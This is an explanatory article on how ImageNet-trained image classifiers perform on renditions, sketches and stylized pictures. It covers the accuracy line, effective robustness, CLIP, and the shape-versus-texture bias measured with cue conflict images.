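# Image classifiers on renditions, sketches and stylized pictures: what happens when training cues disappear

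## Background: visual cues, shifted test sets and effective robustness

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "lighthouse" or "strawberry". Much classifier research uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Neural networks trained only on those photographs recognize new photographs well but do far worse on renditions, which are depictions other than photographs, such as paintings, cartoons, sketches and toys. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) tested ResNet-50, a widely used network with about 25 million parameters, on 200 kinds of object. It labelled 92.1 percent of the photographs correctly and 36.1 percent of the renditions. People seem to have much less trouble. Hendrycks and colleagues cite 1988 work by Irving Biederman and Ginny Ju, who found that people recognize line drawings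 as quickly and accurately as photographs.

### What a classifier learns from

Training begins with a large set of correctly labeled images and a network whose weights (internal settings) are random numbers. The network processes a batch of images and outputs a probability for every label on the list. A formula called the loss converts these probabilities into a number that is low when the correct labels have high probability. The training program then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this with the next batch.

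No one defines a lighthouse in this procedure, so the network can use any cue. A cue is any property of an image from which a classifier can infer the class, such as texture, colour, outline or background. Suppose that nine in ten photographs labelled "lighthouse" show the sea, and that few other photographs do. Weights that respond to blue water then lower the loss, as do weights that respond to a tapering tower. The loss has no term that separates cues belonging to the object from cues that only appear alongside it. More photographs of the same kind will not fix this, because most of them will also show the sea. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) make the related point that when a model learns from examples alone, many hypotheses about the intended concept can fit the data, because one picture contains many visual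 concepts.

Researchers have mostly explained failures on unfamiliar images by saying that deep networks are very good at finding patterns that hold across their training set, but that many of those patterns don't hold elsewhere. Radford and colleagues caution that most of the studies behind this explanation tested only models trained on ImageNet, so the failures could be due to deep learning, ImageNet, or some combination of the two.

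Not every such pattern is spurious. The ImageNet classes include 120 dog breeds, and coat colour and texture presumably help distinguish one terrier from another. These cues are good evidence in a photograph, but a pencil outline lacks them. Accuracy on drawings depends on whether cues survive the change of medium, and even cues that define the object can be lost.

### ImageNet and the photographs-only rule

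Earlier collections held tens of thousands of labelled images. ImageNet, which appeared in 2009, started with more than 3 million, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). Its categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. The commonly used version dates from 2012 and has 1,000 classes. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists 1,281,167 training images (732 to 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organizers keep the test labels hidden, so the validation images usually serve as the standard test photographs.

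To find candidate images, the team searched for class names on several image search engines, in English and in translation. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then checked whether each image showed the object. For variety, the team encouraged them to accept cluttered scenes and partly hidden objects, so the photographs contain much besides the object. Russakovsky and colleagues found that the object fills 35.8 percent of the picture in an average class. The rest shows surroundings that may or may not be related to the label.

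According to Hendrycks and colleagues, ImageNet's collectors instructed workers to select "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." A handful of classes, including triceratops, contain many renditions anyway. For most classes, though, the training images show fur, brick and fruit skin as they appear in photographs, and hardly ever as brush strokes or stitches.

The validation photographs came from the same kind of search and the same procedure as the training photographs, so a cue that predicts the label in the training set also predicts it in the validation set. A high validation score therefore doesn't show which cues the classifier used, and finding out requires testing it on a different kind of image.

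### Two accuracies and a line

ImageNet accuracy is the share of standard ImageNet test photographs for which the network's first choice is correct. Shifted accuracy is the same share on a shifted test set, which is drawn from a different kind of image. If the shifted set covers only some of the 1,000 classes, the matching ImageNet accuracy is calculated on only those classes. For ResNet-50, this restriction raises ImageNet accuracy from 76.1 percent on all 1,000 classes to 92.1 percent on the 200 classes that have renditions, according to *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020). Hendrycks and colleagues picked those 200 classes partly so that only egregious confusions would count as errors.

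A scatter plot can show each model as a point, with ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical. The accuracy line is the straight line that best fits these points. A model that lost no accuracy on the new images would sit on the diagonal, where both accuracies are equal, but in practice the points fall below it. The diagonal is a sensible ideal only if the images are readable and the labels correct, which is why Taori and colleagues chose test sets that people had thoroughly reviewed.

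The models also fall very close to the line. Taori and colleagues plotted 78 standard models on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected by following the original ImageNet process, and the line explained nearly all the variation in shifted accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports an R² of 0.996 for 219 models on the same test set, where 1 is a perfect fit. Taori and colleagues saw the same broad pattern on renditions and sketches.

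Existing theory does not predict such a regular pattern. Classical results limit the difference between a model's two accuracies to some distance between the two kinds of data, but when that distance is large, the limit allows almost any shifted accuracy. On some datasets, shifted accuracy does vary widely. Miller and colleagues describe a task of detecting tumours in tissue slides where the test slides came from a new hospital. Among models with 95 percent accuracy on familiar slides, accuracy on the new ones ranged from about 50 percent, which is chance level, to 95 percent. The accuracy line is an empirical finding about particular pairs of test sets, so it needs to be checked for each new pair.

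Where a line exists, ordinary changes to training move a model along it. Miller and colleagues varied model size, optimization settings, training time and the amount of training data on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and their models stayed on the line. Taori and colleagues cut the ImageNet training set by factors of up to 32. Accuracy fell, but the weaker models stayed on the line relating ImageNet accuracy to ImageNetV2 accuracy. At least within these ranges, adding photographs of the same kind moves a model up the same line.

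### Logit and probit scales

Accuracy must lie between 0 and 100 percent, but a straight line fitted to plain percentages eventually leaves that range. Researchers therefore stretch both axes near the ends before fitting. The logit scale replaces an accuracy $p$ (as a fraction) with $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The probit scale replaces it with $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, which is the point on a bell curve with a fraction $p$ of the area to its left. Accuracies of 50, 90 and 99 percent become 0, 2.20 and 4.60 on the logit scale, and 0, 1.28 and 2.33 on the probit scale.

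The logit and probit scales give more weight to gains near the top. Going from 98 to 99 percent halves the number of errors, and that step is about 18 times as long as the step from 50 to 51 percent on the logit scale and about 11 times as long on the probit scale. Taori and colleagues use logits. Miller and colleagues mostly use probits, and report that the linear trends are substantially more precise on either scale than with raw accuracies. A line's slope depends on the scale, so it means little unless the scale is stated.

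On logit axes, with $x$ for ImageNet accuracy and $\beta(x)$ for the shifted accuracy on the line, the line reads

$$\ln\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)} = a + b\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

Here $b$ is the slope, which measures how fast shifted accuracy rises along the line. The diagonal has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. The offset is how far the line lies below the diagonal. If the slope is not 1, the offset varies along the line, and $a$ gives its value at an ImageNet accuracy of 50 percent, where the second term is zero.

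### Effective robustness

A new training method that raises accuracy on sketches may help with sketches in particular, or it may produce a better classifier of photographs, which then moves up the accuracy line as any better classifier would. Taori and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two hypothetical models. The first falls from 80 percent on the standard test set to 75 percent on the shifted one, and the second falls from 90 to 76. The second model is one point more accurate on the shifted set, but Taori and colleagues would call the first more robust because it loses only 5 points to the shift, while the second loses 14.

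Their measure, effective robustness, compares a model with the accuracy line. If $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ is the ImageNet accuracy of a model $f$ and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ its shifted accuracy, then

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

A model on the line has $\rho = 0$, and a positive $\rho$ is the number of percentage points by which the model's accuracy is above the line. The line is fit to logit-transformed accuracies, but $\rho$ is calculated from ordinary accuracies.

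In an invented example, the line has $a = -1.5$ and $b = 0.8$. An ImageNet accuracy of 80 percent has a logit of 1.386. Multiplying by 0.8 and subtracting 1.5 gives −0.391, which converts back to a shifted accuracy of 40.3 percent. The same steps from 90 percent give 56.4 percent. The example has three models, the first two on the line and the third above it.

| Invented model | ImageNet accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Drop | Line's prediction | Effective robustness |
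|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80.0 | 40.3 | 39.7 | 40.3 | 0 |
| Q | 90.0 | 56.4 | 33.6 | 56.4 | 0 |
| R | 80.0 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 40.3 | 14.7 |

Model Q has the highest shifted accuracy, but this is just what the line predicts from its ImageNet accuracy. The size of the drop from ImageNet to shifted accuracy is also misleading. It is six points smaller for Q than for P, even though both models lie on the line and only R departs from it.

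The value of $\rho$ depends on which models define the line. Taori and colleagues fit $\beta$ only to standard models, which are trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet set and use no special robustness technique. They acknowledge that on other test sets the baseline might follow a different trend or depend on further properties, such as the network's design.

A model with a positive $\rho$ isn't necessarily useful, because a technique can lift a model above the line while lowering both its standard and shifted accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a technique produces. One measure can be positive while the other is negative. In one of their tests, which scores a model on the worst frame in each short stretch of video, networks trained to withstand tiny, deliberately harmful pixel changes had an average effective robustness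 of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions among them scored on average 8.5 points lower than an ordinary ResNet-50.

### CLIP

The best-known model above the lines is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI presented in 2021. Radford and colleagues trained it on 400 million pairs of images and their accompanying text from the web. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers of the same length. Training uses 32,768 pairs at a time and adjusts the networks so that the two lists point in similar directions for each true pair and in different directions for every mismatched pair. In this contrastive training, the model has to pick out which text goes with which image, without a fixed list of classes.

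CLIP can use the same ability to classify images. The user writes each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a lighthouse", and CLIP encodes the sentences and assigns an image to the one whose encoding best matches the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples from the target dataset. The best CLIP model used this way equals the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without having trained on any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled photographs. To collect CLIP's training data, Radford and colleagues searched for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, so a captioned cartoon of a lighthouse can pass the filter as readily as a captioned photograph.

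When test images lack the texture, colour or background that photographs supply, what determines the slope and offset of an accuracy line, and what puts a model above it? Radford and colleagues suggested several possible reasons for CLIP's position above the line, without deciding among them: the size and diversity of its training data, the supervision from language, and the absence of any training on ImageNet.

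## What each test set takes away and what it leaves

The standard test sets of renditions, sketches and stylized pictures remove different cues, and some keep more than a reader would expect from their names. In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) point out that photographs tend to show sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land. A pencil drawing of a sea turtle on white paper keeps the flat shell and fins but leaves out the water.

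*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines texture as an image region whose statistics are the same from place to place. Fur, brick and a wall of bottles qualify, but a single bottle does not. The paper also distinguishes an object's silhouette, its outer boundary in the picture, from its shape, which includes the contours inside that boundary, such as the edge of a wing folded against a bird's body. Here "outline" means the outer boundary, and "inner contours" means the contours inside it.

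### Absent, uninformative and misleading cues

In a test picture, a cue such as texture can be absent, uninformative or misleading. Texture is absent from a solid black silhouette of a cat, which shows no fur. If a program repaints the cat in the style of a randomly chosen painting, the picture has plenty of texture, but it is uninformative because it is unrelated to cats or any other class. If the program instead gives the cat an elephant's skin, the texture is misleading because in photographs it goes with the label "elephant".

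With $Y$ for the label and $T$ for the texture, texture is statistically uninformative when

$$P(Y=k \mid T=t) = P(Y=k)$$

for every class $k$ and texture $t$. Knowing the texture then doesn't change the odds of any class. Oddly, this condition alone doesn't separate the brushwork from the elephant skin. Geirhos and colleagues built their cue conflict images from 16 categories, with exactly five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape with a texture. Across the whole set, then, the texture is as unrelated to the shape as a random painting would be. The elephant skin misleads because of the training data, where it nearly always comes with the label "elephant". A cue can only mislead a classifier that learned to use it.

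A misleading texture should push wrong answers towards one predictable class. Random brushwork may also raise the score of a class whose texture it happens to resemble, but that class will vary from picture to picture, so the wrong answers should scatter. For a network that relies on texture, an uninformative texture therefore adds noise to whatever evidence the outline provides.

### ImageNet-R

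ImageNet-R, the set of renditions that Hendrycks and colleagues collected, has 30,000 images in 200 classes. Most come from Flickr, where the team searched for class names combined with a medium, as in "lighthouse cartoon". Other media included embroidery, graffiti, origami, plush objects, sculpture, tattoos and video games. Mechanical Turk workers picked out the results that showed the class. Graduate students then checked that each label was correct and that no image deserved two labels.

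ImageNet-R also includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, an older set with about 50 drawings per class. ImageNet-R has 200 classes, so at most about 10,000 of its images, or a third, could come from ImageNet-Sketch. A model that does well on line drawings will score higher on both sets, so their results are not independent evidence.

ImageNet-R doesn't consistently keep or remove any one cue. Most paintings and toys have colour, while line drawings usually don't. The outline generally survives, but cartoonists exaggerate it and origami simplifies it. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) lists photographs of food art among the dataset's contents, and these have the lighting and surroundings of any other photograph. Some rendition sets even contain natural images, which matters for judging CLIP. Basart, one of the dataset's creators, writes in the thesis *Towards Robustness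 of Neural Networks* (2021) that ImageNet-R emphasizes shape over texture. That seems a fair description of the average image, but it isn't true of every image.

### ImageNet-Sketch

Wang and colleagues wanted a set of sketches that matched the ImageNet validation set in size and covered all 1,000 classes. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name, restricted the results to black and white, and fetched 100 images per class. They then deleted irrelevant images and images of similar but different classes by hand. For classes with fewer than 50 images left, they added flipped and rotated copies of the remaining images.

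The paper and the project page, *ImageNet Sketch*, both give 50,000 images, or 50 per class. The dataset catalogue for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, lists 50,889, so some classes must have more than 50. Hendrycks and colleagues found worse flaws when they reused the drawings. They had to discard mirrored duplicates, some entirely black images, and the whole "pirate ship" class, which Wang and colleagues had collected incorrectly. One bad class in 1,000 hardly affects overall accuracy. The duplicates matter more for rare subjects, because a class with flipped copies contains fewer than 50 independent drawings, and a model that fails on one drawing will probably also fail on its mirror image.

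The search filter guarantees that the images have no colour, but they can still contain more than bare lines. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* describes the contents as sketches, paintings, drawings and illustrations. A shaded pencil drawing has grey tones, and an artist who draws fur with many fine strokes adds a kind of texture. An example from Wang and colleagues suggests that networks respond to this texture. AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, labelled one drawing of an Afghan hound as a mop, with 74 percent confidence. They think this happened because the dog's coat looks like the head of a mop, which would mean that the drawn texture misled the network.

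### Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet by computer from ImageNet itself. They repainted every photograph once, in the style of a painting that their program picked at random from a collection of 79,434. The stylized validation images serve as the test set, so there are 50,000 of them in the usual 1,000 classes. (They stylized the training photographs as well, to retrain networks on them.)

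The method is called AdaIN, for adaptive instance normalization, and Xun Huang and Serge Belongie introduced it in 2017. It works in four steps:

1. A trained network, the encoder, converts the photograph into a stack of grids called channels. Each channel records how strongly one visual pattern, such as a diagonal stripe, appears at each position.
2. The encoder does the same with the painting.
3. In each channel, the program shifts and rescales the photograph's values until their mean and standard deviation equal the painting's.
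4. A second network, the decoder, turns the adjusted grids back into a picture.

If $x$ is the photograph's value at some position in a channel, $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the photograph's mean and standard deviation in that channel, and $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the painting's, the new value is

$$x' = \sigma_s\,\frac{x-\mu_p}{\sigma_p} + \mu_s.$$

Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in a photograph of a turtle, and a value of 4 at the edge of the shell. If the channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 in the painting, AdaIN changes the value at that edge to 16, which is still two standard deviations above the mean. The positions with the highest values in a channel keep the highest values, so the layout of the picture survives. But the painting sets how much of each pattern there is overall and how much it varies, which largely determines colour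 and texture. AdaIN can also blend the result with the original photograph, but Geirhos and colleagues left the stylization at full strength.

BagNets can test whether Stylized-ImageNet removes texture as a cue, because these versions of ResNet-50 can only combine information within small patches. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet had the correct class among its five best guesses for 70.0 percent of images. The figure fell to 10.0 percent when the BagNet was trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet. Stylization therefore removes most of the useful information in small patches. A little remains, possibly from fragments of edges, since blind guessing would give only 0.5 percent.

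AdaIN repaints the background along with the object, so blue water in a picture of a lighthouse no longer looks blue or wet. The horizon and the outline of a boat behind the lighthouse stay in the same place, so a network that uses the background can still use its layout.

### Silhouettes and edges

The remaining sets are much smaller. Geirhos and colleagues began with 160 colour pictures of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, bicycle, clock and oven. Most came from a Google image search. The researchers then made three altered versions of each picture.

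The researchers made the greyscale version by removing the colour. For the silhouette, a program traced the object and filled it in with black, and the researchers corrected the results by hand where necessary, because no simple program can determine that a car's wheel should be black but the hole in a doughnut should not. For the edge version, they converted the picture to grey, blurred it slightly, and applied the Canny edge detector, which draws a line wherever brightness changes sharply. The blur smooths away most of the fur, but larger markings, such as the border between dark and light patches of a dog's coat, can still leave a line.

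Some silhouettes are hard for any classifier because the outer boundary gives little information about the class. A keyboard's silhouette is little more than a rectangle, and so is an oven's. The edge versions still show the keys and the oven door.

A silhouette removes a photograph's texture, but it also adds a large patch of pure black, which is unusual input for a network trained on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues note that networks tend to perform badly after any large change in image statistics, so low accuracy on silhouettes doesn't prove that networks need texture. They made the cue conflict images partly to get around this problem.

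The table shows what happens to the four cues in each test set. "Kept" means the cue still points to the right class about as well as it did in the photograph.

| Set | Images and classes | Texture | Colour | Background | Outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 in 200 | Varies, from imitated to misleading | Often kept, absent in many drawings | Varies | Mostly kept, sometimes exaggerated |
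| ImageNet-Sketch | About 50,000 in 1,000 | Mostly absent, some drawn in | Absent | Mostly absent | Kept, but redrawn |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 50,000 in 1,000 | Uninformative | Uninformative | Layout kept, surfaces uninformative | Mostly kept |
| Greyscale | 160 in 16 | Kept | Absent | Absent (white) | Kept |
| Edges | 160 in 16 | Mostly absent | Absent | Absent (white) | Kept, with inner contours |
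| Silhouettes | 160 in 16 | Absent | Absent | Absent (white) | Kept, without inner contours |
| Cue conflict | 1,280 in 16 | Misleading | Mostly misleading | Filled with the misleading texture | Kept |

### Paintings, plush toys and tattoos

Some renditions don't fit the scheme neatly. In a detailed oil painting of a golden retriever on a lawn, the painter has imitated the fur, the grass and the colours, so all of them still indicate the right class, though probably less strongly than in a photograph. The brushstrokes also add a fine pattern. The painter chose those strokes to depict fur, whereas in Stylized-ImageNet, AdaIN applies strokes that someone made for another subject. A network that relies on texture may do well on an oil painting like this because it closely resembles a photograph.

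Which cues a plush toy keeps depends on the class. The picture is usually an ordinary photograph of a real object, with natural light and perhaps a bed or a shop shelf behind it. A plush polar bear is white and furry, so its texture and colour are helpful. A plush lobster is also furry, which is misleading because fur suggests a mammal. The outline changes too, since toys tend to be rounder than the animals they depict.

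A tattoo of a scorpion may show the animal's outline very clearly while leaving out its texture and natural colour. In place of the scorpion's usual surroundings, the picture contains a person's arm, which has its own texture and an outline that may be larger and have more contrast than the scorpion's. The skin is mostly uninformative about the class, since people get tattoos of many kinds of object. But a classifier still has to pick out the drawn scorpion from the real arm, which it doesn't have to do with a pencil sketch on white paper.

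ResNet-50's 36 percent accuracy on ImageNet-R is an average over pictures in which texture helps, is missing, or suggests the wrong class. Two models could reach the same average by doing well on different kinds of pictures.

### How classes and images were chosen

The 200 classes make ImageNet-R easier than a random sample of ImageNet would be. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted only egregious mistakes to count as errors, and they wanted dependable labels, which ruled out asking workers to tell a drawing of a Norwich terrier from one of a Norfolk terrier. They also preferred classes that people often depict, since renditions of strawberries, for example, were easier to find than those of radiators. Objects that artists like to draw may well be easy to recognize from a drawing. If so, the set underrepresents objects that people and models recognize by surface detail.

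Their list still includes some fine distinctions. It has 31 dog breeds, including the whippet and the Italian greyhound, and both the toy poodle and the standard poodle. The two poodles differ mainly in size, which may be impossible to judge from a cartoon.

ImageNet-Sketch includes all 120 dog breeds and radiators, and a classifier has to choose among 1,000 labels. A gap between a model's accuracy on ImageNet-R and on ImageNet-Sketch is therefore weak evidence about renditions versus sketches unless both figures cover the same classes.

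Filtering by a model would be more serious, because if a team keeps only the images that ResNet-50 gets wrong, ResNet-50 and similar networks score badly by construction, and their ranking against other models becomes partly an artefact. TensorFlow's catalogue entry for ImageNet-R describes such a filter, but this is almost certainly a mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues mention only human filtering, as does Basart's thesis, and ResNet-50's scores also suggest that the entry is wrong. ResNet-50 classifies more than a third of ImageNet-R correctly, compared with 2.2 percent of ImageNet-A, a different set whose images were chosen because they are difficult for that network. Wang and colleagues describe no model filter for ImageNet-Sketch either, and Stylized-ImageNet includes every validation image.

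Geirhos and colleagues also used models to choose their 160 objects, but in the opposite direction, and replaced any picture that one of their four networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) misclassified. This makes sense for cue conflict images, where putting an elephant's texture on a cat's shape is a useful test only if the network can recognize the texture. For silhouettes and edges, it means that all four networks start at 100 percent on the original pictures, including some they only just got right, and almost any alteration will make them misclassify some of those. Part of the drop in accuracy would probably appear even if the alteration removed nothing important. The pictures were not selected by whether people classified them correctly, so people's starting accuracy was not raised in the same way.

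### Human accuracy and wrong labels

A network's failure on a picture is not very surprising if people can't recognize the picture either. The best evidence on human recognition is for the small sets. Geirhos and colleagues showed each picture for a fraction of a second, followed by a patch of visual noise, and gave participants a second and a half to click on one of 16 categories. People and networks both recognized nearly all the colour and greyscale pictures. Networks were far less accurate than people on silhouettes, and the difference was even larger on edges. Only ten people took part in each of those two experiments, but the choice of participants is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Because participants chose among only 16 categories, the results don't show how accurate people would be with 1,000 classes.

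Neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues measured human accuracy on their test sets. The 1,000-class task is hard for people even on ordinary photographs. Russakovsky and colleagues had two trained annotators label ImageNet test images, with five guesses per image. One was wrong on 5.1 percent of 1,500 images, and the other on 12.0 percent of a smaller sample. Someone who can recognize a small terrier in a drawing may still not know which breed it is, so human accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch is surely well short of 100 percent.

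Wrong labels further reduce the highest score a classifier can get. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 6 percent of ImageNet validation images have label errors. Stylized-ImageNet reuses those images and labels, so it has the same errors, and the two sets are comparable in this respect. A flawless classifier would be marked correct on about 94 percent of either set.

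The only estimate of how many sketches and renditions are mislabeled is partial, and it is easy to misread because it mixes them with other images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) audits ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that models failed on, about half of them from ImageNet and the rest from other sets. The audit's sample of 275 images mixes sketches, ObjectNet photographs of objects in unusual positions and places, and images from three smaller sources, renditions among them. Its two judges agreed that 30.5 percent of this sample was mislabeled, compared with 17 percent for the images from ImageNet. After correcting for the judges' own mistakes, the audit puts the rate for the mixed sample between 32 and 72 percent.

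These error rates describe a collection of model failures, not ImageNet-Sketch or ImageNet-R as a whole. An accurate model nearly always fails on an image with a wrong label, so mislabeled images are overrepresented among its failures, alongside difficult pictures. The two rounds of human checking for ImageNet-R should also have caught many errors. Still, the audit suggests that when a strong model fails on a sketch, the label is worth checking.

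### Found pictures and edited pictures

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch contain pictures that people made for their own reasons. Someone who draws a sea turtle leaves out the water and the colour, and probably also chooses a side view, shows the whole animal and puts it in the middle of the page. Some of these changes make the picture harder for a network to classify, and others make it easier. Basart notes that naturally occurring shifts often alter many factors at once in unknown ways. No photograph shows the same turtle in the same pose, so drawings and photographs can only be compared by their averages over whole classes.

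Edited sets have matching photographs. Stylized-ImageNet, for example, keeps the object, pose, framing and label the same, so any change in accuracy must come from the edit. However, an edit may change several cues at once. A silhouette removes texture, colour and inner contours, and only the greyscale pictures change a single cue.

Comparing the edited versions with one another helps to separate the effects of losing each cue. The drop in accuracy from colour to greyscale measures the effect of losing colour. Going from greyscale to edges removes most of the texture and shading, and going from edges to silhouettes removes the inner contours. The separation is imperfect because each step also makes the picture look less like a photograph. None of these sets changes only the background, but researchers have built others that do.

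Edited pictures can show that a network depends on a cue, while found pictures show how accurate it is on drawings and paintings that people make. The two kinds of test don't seem to rank models in the same order. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they were trained. Models that ranked high on one benchmark tended to rank high on most of the others, but Stylized-ImageNet and a test using pixel changes designed to cause errors were exceptions. Among these models, a high score on Stylized-ImageNet's random brushwork is a poor guide to accuracy on real renditions. All 48 share one design, and none used training data beyond ImageNet, so the pattern may not hold more widely.

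## Which cue wins when shape and texture disagree

Silhouettes and edge drawings look so unlike photographs that they can't show whether networks need texture. Geirhos and colleagues therefore used cue conflict images, whose shape and texture come from different classes, so the classifier's answer shows which had more influence.

### The cue conflict experiment

Five of the 16 classes are animals (cat, dog, bear, elephant and bird), five are vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane), and six are everyday objects (chair, oven, clock, bottle, knife and keyboard). Geirhos and colleagues used their 160 object pictures on white backgrounds for the shapes and collected 48 more photographs, three per class, for the textures. An animal's texture was usually a patch of skin or fur that filled the frame. Manufactured objects often have no distinctive surface, so the texture was a photograph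 of many copies of the object together.

To combine the pictures, the researchers used a slower form of style transfer than AdaIN, which Leon Gatys and colleagues published in 2016. It changes the pixels of an image little by little until the image meets two targets inside a trained network. The content target is the set of channel values that the object photograph produces at each position, which preserves the layout. The style target comes from the texture photograph and is a table called a Gram matrix. If $F_{ik}$ is the value of channel $i$ at position $k$, its entries are

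$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}.$$

An entry in the matrix is large when two visual patterns are often strong in the same places. The matrix doesn't record where those places are, because each entry is a sum over all positions. It can therefore describe wrinkled grey skin without describing an elephant's outline.

Ten people looked at all 1,280 images, which took 47 minutes. The researchers asked them to click on the object they saw and told them there was no right or wrong answer. The four ImageNet networks from the silhouette and edge tests classified the same images. The researchers grouped the networks' 1,000 classes into the 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat". They left out the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same class.

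If $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9 percent. AlexNet scored 42.9 percent, GoogLeNet 31.2, ResNet-50 22.1 and VGG-16 17.2. All four networks preferred texture, though AlexNet only slightly. A larger network trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs, also preferred texture, so the preference isn't unique to networks trained on ImageNet.

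The formula ignores answers that match neither cue, which are common. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, repeated the test with their own ResNet-50. Its answer matched the shape's class for 11.7 percent of the images and the texture's class for 48.4 percent, which gives a shape bias of 19.5 percent. For the remaining 40 percent, its answer matched neither.

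### The cat with elephant skin

The best-known image in the set has the shape of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues give ResNet-50's three most probable labels for each of the cat photograph, the elephant skin photograph and the combined image.

| Image | Most probable | Next | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photograph | Tabby cat, 71.1% | Grey fox, 17.3% | Siamese cat, 3.3% |
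| Elephant skin | Indian elephant, 81.4% | Indri, 10.3% | Black swan, 8.2% |
| Cat with elephant skin | Indian elephant, 63.9% | Indri, 26.4% | Black swan, 9.6% |

ResNet-50 gives the combined image the same three labels, in the same order, as the skin alone. Two of them, indri (a lemur) and black swan, are wrong for the skin too, and neither animal looks like a cat. The three probabilities add up to 99.9 percent, leaving about 0.1 percent for all other labels, including every kind of cat. To a person, the picture is obviously a cat. The researchers picked this image as an illustration, though, and ResNet-50 chose the shape in about a fifth of the images where its answer matched either the shape or the texture.

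### Where the preference comes from

Convolutional networks, the type to which all four belong, can learn shape, so something about training on ImageNet must favour texture. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 directly on conflicting images, with either the shape or the texture as the correct answer. Their cleanest test used Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter form a different large letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and training time for the large letter.

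Random cropping partly explains why classifiers favour texture over shape. In standard training, the program cuts a random piece out of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8 percent of its area, and enlarges it to full size. A small piece of a cat photograph may show plenty of fur but no complete outline. When Hermann and colleagues cropped around the centre instead, shape bias rose from 19.5 to 28.4 percent in ResNet-50 and from 28.2 to 37.5 percent in AlexNet, but ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6 to 70.7 percent.

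Other changes to the training photographs had a larger combined effect. Hermann and colleagues added them to ResNet-50's training one after another, so each row of the table includes all the changes above it.

| Change to training | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| Colour distortion | 25.8 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| Blur | 30.7 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
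| Noise | 36.1 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| Alterations applied to more images | 55.2 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| Three times as much training | 62.2 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

The final network classifies mostly by shape, although it was trained without stylized pictures. It is also 8 points more accurate on sketches than the ordinary network. Colour distortion alone accounted for 5.7 of those points but raised shape bias by only 6. The remaining changes raised shape bias by another 36 points but sketch accuracy by only 2.4. This comparison slightly understates how much they helped, because ImageNet accuracy was falling and sketch accuracy would normally fall with it, but shape bias is still a poor guide to how much each change helped on sketches.

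The labels could also encourage networks to rely on texture, since coats help to tell dog breeds apart. To test this, Hermann and colleagues trained networks with several objectives that need no class labels, then fitted only the final layers to ImageNet's labels. A ResNet-50 trained to detect how far a picture was rotated had a shape bias of 32.3 percent, compared with 21.9 percent for the ordinary version. Training with SimCLR, a contrastive method that matches altered copies of the same photograph, gave a shape bias of 37.0 percent. But a network trained with SimCLR's alterations and ordinary labels scored 40.4 percent, so the alterations probably mattered more than the absence of labels. Another label-free objective lowered the score to 14.4 percent.

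Network design made a modest difference to shape bias. Replacing convolution with local attention, an operation that weights nearby positions by their content, left shape bias about the same (20.2 percent, compared with 23.2 percent for convolution). Three networks modeled on the primate visual system had shape biases between 14.9 and 36.7 percent. Among 16 strong ImageNet models, the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias.

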